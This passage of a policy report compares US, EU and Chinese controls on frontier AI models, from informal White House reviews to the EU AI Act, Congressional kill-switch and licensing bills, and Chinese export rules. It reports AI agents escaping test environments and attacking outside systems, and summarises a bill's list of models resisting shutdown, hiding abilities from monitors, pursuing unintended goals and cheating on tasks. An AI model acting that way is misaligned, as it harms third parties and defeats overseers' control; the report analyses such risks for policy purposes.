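Critics disagree about the remedy. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, and thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and court review. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that the United States needs the kind of formal body that the order disclaims, because unpredictable pauses push customers towards Chinese models. On this view, an informal licence gives the government most of the control that a formal one would, but gives the company none of the protections. An applicant for a reactor licence after 1954 could ask for a hearing and go to court, but a developer that gets a worried phone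 call from the White House probably has nothing to challenge, because it has received no formal decision.

The think tank also describes two hypothetical cases. In one, officials give the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election but refuse the Democrats. In the other, they hold back a company that competes with one the president's family has invested in. The list of trusted partners ought to be public, because at present nobody outside the process could detect such favouritism.

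### What officials have not disclosed

Companies cannot be sure which models the framework covers. One source told Axios that the definition basically relies on developers to know when they are making a new frontier model. That may work for OpenAI and Anthropic, which talk to officials often. A smaller company whose model is excellent at finding flaws but otherwise ordinary would have to guess. Many companies with less advanced systems appear likely to be left out.

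The total length of a review is also uncertain. The partner stage that follows the government's 30 days could last two weeks, as it did for GPT-5.6, or several months. Officials could ask for changes and then want to test the new version, and the order does not settle whether that test would start a second 30-day period.

The leaked details include no way to appeal. The order puts the NSA director in charge of designating models, but the framework spreads the review across several offices, so a developer facing an objection may not know which office raised it or who could overrule it. In June, Anthropic appealed by sending its engineers to Washington to negotiate. A company without Anthropic's money and contacts could not count on the same access.

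Allied governments have a particular interest in who counts as a trusted partner. In August Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify, and on October 13 *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed sharing with other governments as unresolved. Britain's AI Security Institute has been testing American models before release, and it found weaknesses in Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. If the framework treats the institute as a trusted partner, the institute might have to wait until the US government finishes its own review. If the framework bars early sharing with foreigners, American developers would lose one of their best outside testers, and the British government would not see the models until their release, when hackers in Britain could also use them.

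## Control by statute: the EU AI Act and the bills before Congress

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. An American developer that wants to sell a model in the EU can read most of what officials there expect in the Act and a code of practice, but to release the same model at home it has to work from a framework that US officials have not published. Members of Congress have written bills that would give American officials powers comparable to the Commission's, but none of them is law.

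### Models with "systemic risk"

The AI Act sets some duties for every general-purpose model, such as documenting how the developer trained it. It sets stricter ones for models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause across the EU. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which a cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed could do in about a month. That threshold is a tenth of the 10^26 used in American rules, so the presumption covers many models that fall below the American threshold.

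A developer whose model reaches the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and it can argue that the model is not dangerous despite its size. The Commission can also add a smaller model with comparable abilities, and it can adjust the threshold without a new law.

Article 55 requires developers of these models to test them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. The duty to protect them gives the EU a legal power over security, whereas US agencies have mostly given advice.

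The law does not explain how to do any of this, so independent experts wrote a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it obeys the law. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

The code's safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory must examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale hacking; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, the company decides in advance how much it will accept. It then tests the model, usually with outside evaluators as well as its own staff, and holds back the release if the risk exceeds that limit. It must protect the model's weights against outside criminals and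 its own insiders, roughly RAND's security level SL3. It must report incidents within two to 15 days of learning about them, depending on the harm.

The company gives the Commission a report on each model by the time the model goes on sale, but does not have to wait for approval. The main weakness is that each company sets its own risk limit, although the Commission can challenge it later.

### What the Commission can do and how a company can respond

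The Commission starts by asking the company for documents. If these are not enough, it can demand access to the model, including its source code, and evaluate it or appoint experts to do so. It can then ask the company to obey the law, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although these are formally requests, the Commission can fine a company that ignores them.

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. A company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

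Before restricting a model, the Commission must normally give its reasons and allow the company at least ten working days to reply. It can skip this step in an emergency, but must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards. The company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the company's answer.

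A company that disagrees with the final decision has two months to sue in the EU's General Court, and can later appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Suing does not automatically suspend the decision, but the court can suspend it. The court can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine. By contrast, Anthropic had 90 minutes' notice and no hearing in June.

### The planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI

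The Commission is preparing to use these powers against a frontier developer for the first time, because AI agents got out of test environments. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations' systems during hacking tests. A testing contractor, Irregular, had mistakenly left Claude connected to the real internet, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

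In October the European Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and monitor their models, and KultureGeek reported that it received their answers on November 24. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies.

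The companies' best defence is Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the law does not cover a model still in testing. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they begin to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

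That answer is open to challenge because the exemption depends on whether the developer has put the model on the market, and an escape does not clearly count as doing so. The exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions", but lawmakers wrote that phrase with planned trials in mind.

The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its sale. Bloomberg's sources describe the case as a possible failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption would not help a developer if the escaped models were already on sale in Europe, so the Commission needs to establish which models were involved in each incident.

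Timing may also limit any penalty. The article on fines began to apply on August 2, 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The companies will probably argue that the Commission cannot fine them for anything they did before that date. The Commission could still fine them for later failures, such as misleading answers to its questions.

### The two controls that the EU lacks

The AI Act gives the Commission no control over compute or exports. It cannot decide who buys chips, and national governments issue export licences. The Commission has only partial power over deployment, because the Act does not apply to military or national security uses. The Act would therefore not cover a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

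The EU therefore has less leverage over developers than the US government. It can keep a model out of a market of about 450 million people, but a company willing to lose that market can keep training and selling elsewhere. A developer can also fight the Commission in court without worrying that the same officials will hold up its chips.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in July by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require large developers to keep the technical ability to cut off users and shut down their models. The homeland security secretary, acting through the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA, could order a company to use this ability, but only after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

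The secretary could issue an order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- a model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a model does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- a model hides an ability, intention or action from the systems that monitor it or shut it down
- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

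The second of these sets a high bar, but the fourth sets a very low one. Coding agents sometimes cheat on their tasks, which a strict reader could call pursuing an unintended goal. The main protection for companies is that any order must be "proportionate".

The bill also excludes incidents during red-teaming or other structured testing. OpenAI could have argued that the Hugging Face attack began in a structured test, much as it might invoke the research exemption in Europe. The government would reply that a test stops being controlled once the agents reach the internet. Since that attack is one of the sponsors' main reasons for the bill, they ought to specify in the text whether the exclusion covers such a case.

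A model would be covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40 per cent of full speed, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. That number would rise as computing gets cheaper, but the secretary would have to update the definition every year. The bill covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such technology.

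A company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations of the bill. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force in the meantime. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days after it was issued.

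### The Frontier Act

The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced a longer House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the same month. It would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its requirements would increase with company size.

Every such developer would have to publish a report on each new model by the time it is released, and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers, those that spend at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, would also have to register, publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and hire an outside auditor every year. The largest, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, would also need a separate, government-licensed reviewer to judge whether their precautions were good enough.

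The reporting duty is broad. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the bill, points out that three of the four kinds of critical incident require no harm, and interprets "loss of control" as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. The power to suspend or restrict a model is much narrower. The commerce secretary could use it only when a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

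The secretary would begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it any number of times by making new findings. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and deliberate ones up to ten years in prison.

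| | EU AI Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Frontier Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | European Commission | Homeland security secretary | Commerce secretary |
| Models covered | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Over $100 million of computing | Above 10^26 operations |
| Grounds for stopping a model | Breach of duties or a systemic risk | An incident that has already happened | Imminent catastrophic risk |
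| Hearing beforehand | Yes, except in an emergency | None required | Yes, except in an emergency |
| When a court can review the order | Once the Commission decides | Once the secretary issues it | Only after a final order |
| Highest penalty for a company | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day |

The Frontier Act would bar courts from reviewing a provisional order before the final one, except on constitutional grounds. Commerce's order on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a similar order under the act could also end before a judge had considered whether it met the act's conditions. But the act would have required Lutnick to give Anthropic his reasons, send a copy to Congress within three days and state what would get the order lifted. He might also have struggled to meet the act's standard, since Anthropic could have argued that weaker models gave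 the same help with hacking.

The most important clause for a combined regime bars any official, "including the President", from using any other law to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. It seems intended to prevent a repeat of what happened in June. Officials could get around it by giving a different reason, such as the one about foreign military intelligence in Lutnick's letter. They could also still use export law against smaller models, because the clause protects only those above 10^26 operations.

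That threshold would already exclude most of the Claude models released in 2026. The bill lets officials raise it but not lower it, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover a more efficient model that was just as dangerous.

The bill also gives CAISI no formal role. An earlier draft would have authorised $100 million a year for it, according to Policy Gradients, a publication of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation. Policy Gradients argues that CAISI can supply testing methods without becoming the regulator, but that Congress should fund it heavily. Otherwise the Commerce Department would have to license reviewers without much expertise of its own.

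### The Senate bills after the midterms

On September 29, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, a bill for mandatory safety reviews. One objection is enough to defeat such a request, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Warner had introduced the bill with two other Democrats (PYMNTS, *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*), and without a Republican sponsor it was unlikely to pass by unanimous consent.

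Warner had proposed a different bill in July that would require testing before a public release. The bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) covers models based on what they can do, or could do after modification, and sets no compute threshold. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes this as a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licence, because the NSA would test the model and then only offer guidance. A company could release the model despite a warning, but it would know that the government had a record of the warning.

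Cruz was himself negotiating a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican majority leader, John Thune. The draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Warner told Reuters that much of it dealt with reporting incidents after they happened (*'I'm not a doomer'*). On the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that these talks had stalled too.

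None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists that bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Any bill that Congress does not pass before new members take their seats in January 2027 will lapse.

### What the companies asked for

On June 2, the day Trump signed his order on model reviews, OpenAI published a proposal for a federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the proposal calls for "reverse federalism," in which Congress would copy recent and pending state laws from California, New York and Illinois, then stop the states from adding their own. OpenAI also wanted CAISI to become the government's leading institution for frontier AI. A single national rulebook would save OpenAI money, but the proposal would also extend duties written by three states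 nationwide.

The 10^25 threshold Anthropic wants would cover far more of its own models than the Frontier Act would. In September Dario Amodei went further and called for slower development of AI abilities. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trump dismissed the idea, asking when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

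Outside groups object to the limits these proposals would place on state law. In a letter published by ARI (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports and others asked the Senate for binding standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits, and no limit on stricter state laws. The Frontier Act partly meets the first two demands but not the third, because it would bar new state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier developers.

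### Is legislation too slow?

The EU's experience supports the view that control by statute is slow. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers had to add the rules on general-purpose models later. The Commission could not enforce those rules until more than five years after its proposal. It is now taking about six months to move from the Hugging Face attack to a formal investigation, whereas the Commerce Department shut down Fable 5 three days after its release.

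The Frontier Act would also take effect slowly. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the Commerce Department would have until July to write its main rules, and the government-licensed reviews might not start until mid-2028. House Speaker Mike Johnson says Congress should not rush AI legislation. Business Quarter reports that the British government wants international principles before a dedicated British AI law.

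But the commerce secretary could use the Frontier Act's emergency power on the day the bill became law. Once a statute like this exists, an official can act about as fast as Lutnick did. Congress could also build on the administration's work. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that the June order set up the kind of government test that a mandatory system would need. The objection about speed is therefore strongest against technical details written into the law, such as a compute threshold that officials can only raise.

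Supporters of legislation reply that discretion is harder to plan around than a statute. In *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), Senator Mark Warner's office reports that five Democratic senators complained in August about unpredictable oversight and opaque standards. The Center for American Progress adds that secret rules do not reassure allies or other AI companies. The June order on Fable 5 supports these criticisms because it followed no published standard.

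Published laws can be vague too. Under the Frontier Act, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and honest reviewers could easily disagree about that. The dispute over Europe's research exemption shows that even a long statute can leave a basic question open. With a published law, though, Anthropic and OpenAI can at least read the clause, prepare their arguments and expect a court to settle its meaning for the next developer.

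## China's system of chip guidance, model registration and technology controls

China uses all five controls on AI in some form, but no single authority runs them. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, registers AI services offered to the public. The commerce and science ministries keep a list of technologies that companies may not freely export. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, plans data centres and can cancel foreign takeovers. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles much of the guidance on chip purchases. Some of these controls rest on published rules, while others rest on private instructions to companies that outsiders know about only from people who spoke to reporters.

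| Control | Main agency | Published rules | Known only from press reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | MIIT, sometimes CAC | No general limit for private companies | Requests to justify or delay Nvidia orders |
| State-funded data centres | Unclear | None | Domestic AI chips only |
| Public AI services | CAC | Measures of 2023 and a testing standard | Little |
| Technology exports | Commerce and science ministries | Export catalogue; registration since October 2026 | Talks in July 2026 on limiting foreign access |
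| Foreign takeovers | NDRC | Security reviews of investment | Travel bans on founders during a review |
| Travel | Commerce and immigration authorities | State Council Order 841 | Prior approval for AI staff and some relatives |

### Guidance on chips

MIIT often steers private companies by asking them questions. In August 2025, after the Trump administration agreed to license sales of Nvidia's H20, the ministry asked Alibaba, ByteDance and others why they had chosen the H20 over a Chinese chip, according to Thubron's *China bans Nvidia, AMD, and Intel AI chips from state-funded data centers*. A large company that needs officials' goodwill on many other matters has good reason to treat such a question as an instruction. A few weeks earlier, the CAC had summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip.

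China's guidance on buying Nvidia's stronger H200 chip changed within a week, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026), which covers reports from January 7 to 13. Officials first told companies to pause their orders. Bloomberg then reported that Beijing would probably soon allow commercial purchases, though not by the military, government agencies or state-owned companies. By January 13, officials were telling some companies to buy the chips only when "necessary", without defining the word. Alibaba and ByteDance had reportedly each been ready to order more than 200,000 chips.

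The Decoder thinks the vagueness was deliberate, which is plausible because it lets officials relax the policy if Chinese models fall behind. In September, MIIT reportedly asked companies for their plans to buy another Nvidia chip, the RTX PRO 5500, and told some that it intended to approve them. *China may let ByteDance, Alibaba buy new Nvidia chips* (2026) notes that Reuters could not verify this. The vagueness means developers have to plan training runs without knowing which chips they will be allowed to buy.

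The instruction on state-funded data centres is firmer. Reuters reported in late 2025 that new state-funded projects could use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel their orders, and officials would decide on the others case by case. Most Chinese data centres have received some state money, so this could affect most of the industry. But Thubron points out that Reuters' sources did not know whether the guidance applied nationally or only in certain provinces.

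### The national computing network

In 2022 the NDRC and three other agencies launched a plan called "Eastern Data, Western Computing". It designated eight regions as computing hubs and encouraged companies to move work from the crowded east coast to the west, where power is cheaper. The government also wants to link data centres into a national network, so that a company could buy computing power from whichever centre has spare capacity.

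Such a network suits work that can wait or be split into separate jobs. For training a frontier model, spare capacity spread across eight regions is much less useful than a single cluster, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and signals between distant hubs take thousands of times longer than signals within one building.

Local governments pay many of the subsidies. In July 2025, Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of "compute vouchers", which companies can use to help pay for renting computing power. That November, the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres using domestic chips, after companies complained that these chips used more power than Nvidia's. Officials wanted companies to use domestic chips, but companies were evidently reluctant to do so without the discount.

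### From a training run to a public service

A Chinese start-up building a large chatbot needs no permit for the training run, but it does need chips. It could seek MIIT's approval to buy Nvidia chips, use Huawei's Ascend processors, or rent Nvidia chips abroad. Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily than their rivals on overseas data centres, while DeepSeek and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) have been working with Huawei, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

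The start-up then has to satisfy the CAC. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China but exempt research and internal use. A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing, and officials interpret this category to include most public chatbots. The start-up submits its documents to the CAC's provincial office, which checks them and passes them to Beijing. The law calls this a filing, but in practice it is a licence, because the company cannot launch until the CAC accepts it. The CAC had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025.

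A technical standard from February 2024 set out what the company had to test, and a broadly similar national standard took effect in November 2025. The 2024 version listed 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medicine. It required several checks:

- People inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable.
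- The model answers at least 1,000 test questions covering the 31 risks, and at least 90 per cent of its answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of 300 questions that it ought to refuse.
- It may refuse at most 5 per cent of another 300 questions that it ought to answer, including questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups.

The last check requires the model to discuss politics in an acceptable way, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse to discuss it at all.

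After launch, the company must label AI-generated content and deal with illegal output. Another company that builds an app on the registered model must complete a simpler registration with the local CAC office.

Because of these political requirements, China, unlike the United States, has a routine legal process for testing models before the public can use them. But the tests mostly don't cover the risk of catastrophic misuse. The 2024 standard listed malicious software, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that can deceive people or copy itself as risks companies should pay attention to, but it set no pass mark for any of them, so a model could pass every numerical test and still be very good at breaking into computers.

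### The export list

Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains that companies can export any other technology after registering the contract. The latest full revision of the catalogue, from July 2025, added battery technologies. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the revision, interpreted the additions as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in these technologies.

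On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement 48, which proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export controls. Six would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Beijing law firm. The bans would cover AI that writes and disguises malicious code, and models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category of data under Chinese law. The licences would cover AI tools for finding software flaws, some chip designs, the systems that run clusters of more than 10,000 chips, and the core technology of the largest models, including their weights and source code.

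A model would fall into this last group if it used at least 10^26 operations in training, had at least 2 trillion parameters (the learned numbers in the model), or ranked in the world's top ten. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no Chinese model released by October 20 had reached the training threshold. The largest training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations.

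The second threshold covers more models because of a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model works on each token. A common estimate of training compute is:

operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which, as its name indicates, 95 billion are active at a time. If Alibaba trained it on 30 trillion tokens, it used about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, a sixth of the first threshold. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would have needed about 4.3 × 10^26. ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, so the threshold will probably soon cover most Chinese flagship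 models.

The top-ten test is much vaguer. The draft does not name a body to do the ranking. A model could qualify on overall performance, safety, training efficiency or worldwide use, so a company could need a licence because its model became popular.

How a model is exported matters as much as the model itself. The table shows how the Commerce Ministry, in its published answers, treats a model that needs a licence.

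| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Website, app or online connection to other software | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version running on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| The company's own cloud servers abroad | Export; may qualify for an automatic licence |
| A customer's servers abroad | Export; ordinary licence |
| Publication of the weights | Export; may qualify for an automatic licence |

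The Chinese ministry stated in advance that using a model over the internet does not count as exporting the model's technology. That gave companies a clearer answer than the US Commerce Department did on the question at the centre of the Fable 5 dispute. The ministry also promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, so the controls can reward friendly governments as well as protect secrets.

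The draft was open for comment until November 15. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's analysis from November 20, describes the scope of the controls as still unsettled. Under one part that already applies, companies have had to register with the Commerce Ministry since October 16 before transferring any of the listed technologies abroad, licensing them for use there, or letting a foreigner take control of the technology's owner. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that required registration while the rules were still a draft.

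### Manus and the limits on travel

The rule on foreign control follows a case from earlier in 2026. Engineers in Beijing had built Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research. In 2025 their company closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore without asking Chinese regulators, and in December Meta bought it for more than $2 billion. The Commerce Ministry began an investigation in January. In March officials summoned the two founders to Beijing and later barred them from leaving China, and in April the NDRC ordered the parties to cancel the sale, according to Business Standard's *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*.

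Mint's *China Bans Meta’s Acquisition of Manus on National Security Grounds* explains that China claimed authority over Manus, a Singaporean company, because the original Beijing company still existed. China had more practical leverage over the founders, who were in China. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports that Manus announced in August that it was becoming independent again. Security-review decisions are final under China's Foreign Investment Law, so the companies could not have appealed to a court.

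State Council Order 841, in force since September 15, 2026, lets officials stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if that person has broken export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The order sets no maximum length for such a ban, and people may get no warning, according to National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans*.

The informal limits affect people who have broken no rule. Bloomberg reported in May that AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to travel abroad. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval*, officials had published no criteria for who needed it. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reports that by September officials had told some executives that their spouses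 and children needed approval too, even for short trips.

Travel limits help keep know-how in China, but they may also drive people away. Ambitious graduates now have a reason to leave before they become important enough to need permission to travel, and Chinese researchers abroad have a reason not to return. There is no good evidence yet on how many have left or stayed away for this reason.

### Why Beijing lets companies publish weights

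China has allowed open-weight releases, though they seem out of place in such a protective system. This is partly because the 2023 measures regulate services for the Chinese public, and a company that only uploads weights is not obviously providing one. But officials could have found a way to stop these releases if they had wanted to. In the Transpacifica newsletter article *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, the China scholar Graham Webster infers from their restraint that they did not think the security risk was serious enough.

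ChinaTalk argues that publishing model weights won Chinese companies users and trust abroad, at some cost in revenue. It also suits companies that are short of chips, because foreign users run the models on their own hardware. In July 2026 Xi Jinping publicly encouraged open source, but in the same speech he called for AI to stay secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against treating Xi's encouragement of open source as settled policy, since Chinese leaders routinely insist on both development and security.

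Policy began to change in 2026. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. According to Transpacifica, the talks covered both closed and open models, though any limits might apply only to future models.

The October draft was milder than those talks suggested. It exempts technology that is already public and offers automatic licences for open-source releases. The ministry says companies could export these releases almost as soon as they report them. On October 22, six days after registration began, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

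Companies can still publish model weights, but the ministry now expects advance notice if the model is on its list. Officials can object to a notice, and the ministry could turn the automatic licence into an ordinary one without building a new system. Thorbecke similarly argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is showing it could stop the flow of models, though it is not doing so now.

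Once a model's weights are public, China's content rules still apply to services in China that use the model, but not to copies run abroad. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided for political reasons.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and American rules

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, a week after the draft export rules, and published its weights on November 4. The Next Web reported that Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent; its predecessor had scored 33 per cent. On December 3, K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

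Anyone with enough chips, including Americans, can now run this model, and a skilled group could try to train the missing hacking knowledge back in. The American review covers only closed models, and an export order on an American company would not affect Kimi.

US rules that restrict only American companies therefore give defenders some time to prepare, and how much depends on the gap between the best closed American models and the best open ones. If the gap is six months, a 30-day review can give banks and software companies a useful start on fixing their systems. Keeping an American model from the public for a year would do much less, because attackers could download a comparable one after six months. It would also mean that the best model available to many honest users was Chinese.

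The United States can still influence how quickly Chinese companies produce such models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that action against distillation mainly affects updates to existing models in the near term, while limits on remote computing affect the large pretraining runs behind new flagships. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's gains and credits changes to the model's architecture. A person familiar with the company's operations said that losing all overseas computing power could lengthen the time between major releases from about six months to more than a year.

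Zhipu's GLM-5.5, which had been due in November, may slip to early 2027 or later for the same reason. These forecasts come from people close to the companies and were made within weeks of the new rental rule, so they are weak evidence of its long-term effect. But they suggest that compute controls may do more to slow foreign open-weight models than any US rule on model releases.

### Where agencies, provinces and companies pull apart

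Chinese agencies can act together when a case matters enough to the leadership, as they did over Manus. Chips are harder because two of the government's aims conflict. It wants to protect Huawei's market, which means keeping Nvidia out, but it also wants DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot to keep up with American developers, and for that they need the best chips they can get. The shifting guidance on the H200 looks like an attempt to serve both aims.

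Tencent and Alibaba plan to switch from Nvidia to Chinese chips in 2027 because of American restrictions, according to CNN Indonesia's *Alibaba hingga ByteDance Pindah ke Chip Lokal Usai Pembatasan AS* (2026). Beijing's guidance has also encouraged the use of domestic chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told VOA that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training. He called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs.

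Local governments have their own reasons to build data centres, which bring investment and help officials' careers even if few customers want them. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025, citing Chinese media, that up to 80 per cent of newly built computing capacity was idle. That July, Xi publicly asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. The instruction to use domestic chips then halted some local projects, including one in a north-western province that had planned to use Nvidia chips.

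Provinces also have a role in export licensing because companies normally apply through provincial commerce offices. An office in Zhejiang, home to Alibaba and DeepSeek, has a strong reason to want those companies to sell abroad. Beijing may struggle to get strict decisions from officials whose local economy depends on the applicants.

Companies rarely challenge the government openly, but they have some influence. Before the October draft, officials asked the industry whether to bar foreign manufacturers such as TSMC from making advanced chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba or ByteDance, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. Such a ban would have cut Chinese designers off from the world's best factories. The draft instead offers automatic licences to companies that have their chips made abroad or that build and run their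 own data centres there. The ministry says it listened carefully to major companies, and it seems to have done so on these two points.

Other companies work around the rules by renting chips in South-East Asia, and until the Manus order some start-ups moved to Singapore to get foreign money. The draft export rules would exempt models that are already public when the rules take effect, which gives a company with a model of more than 2 trillion parameters a reason to publish it early. In the short run, the controls may therefore lead to the release of more powerful weights.

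## Proposals for a single government-backed project

Some American proposals would have a single government-backed project build the most advanced AI. This goes further than China's approach, which divides controls among several agencies and leaves model-building to competing companies. The project would aim first for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people, and then for superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability. Nobody has started such a project, so the arguments about it rest mostly on forecasts and historical comparisons.

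### "The Project"

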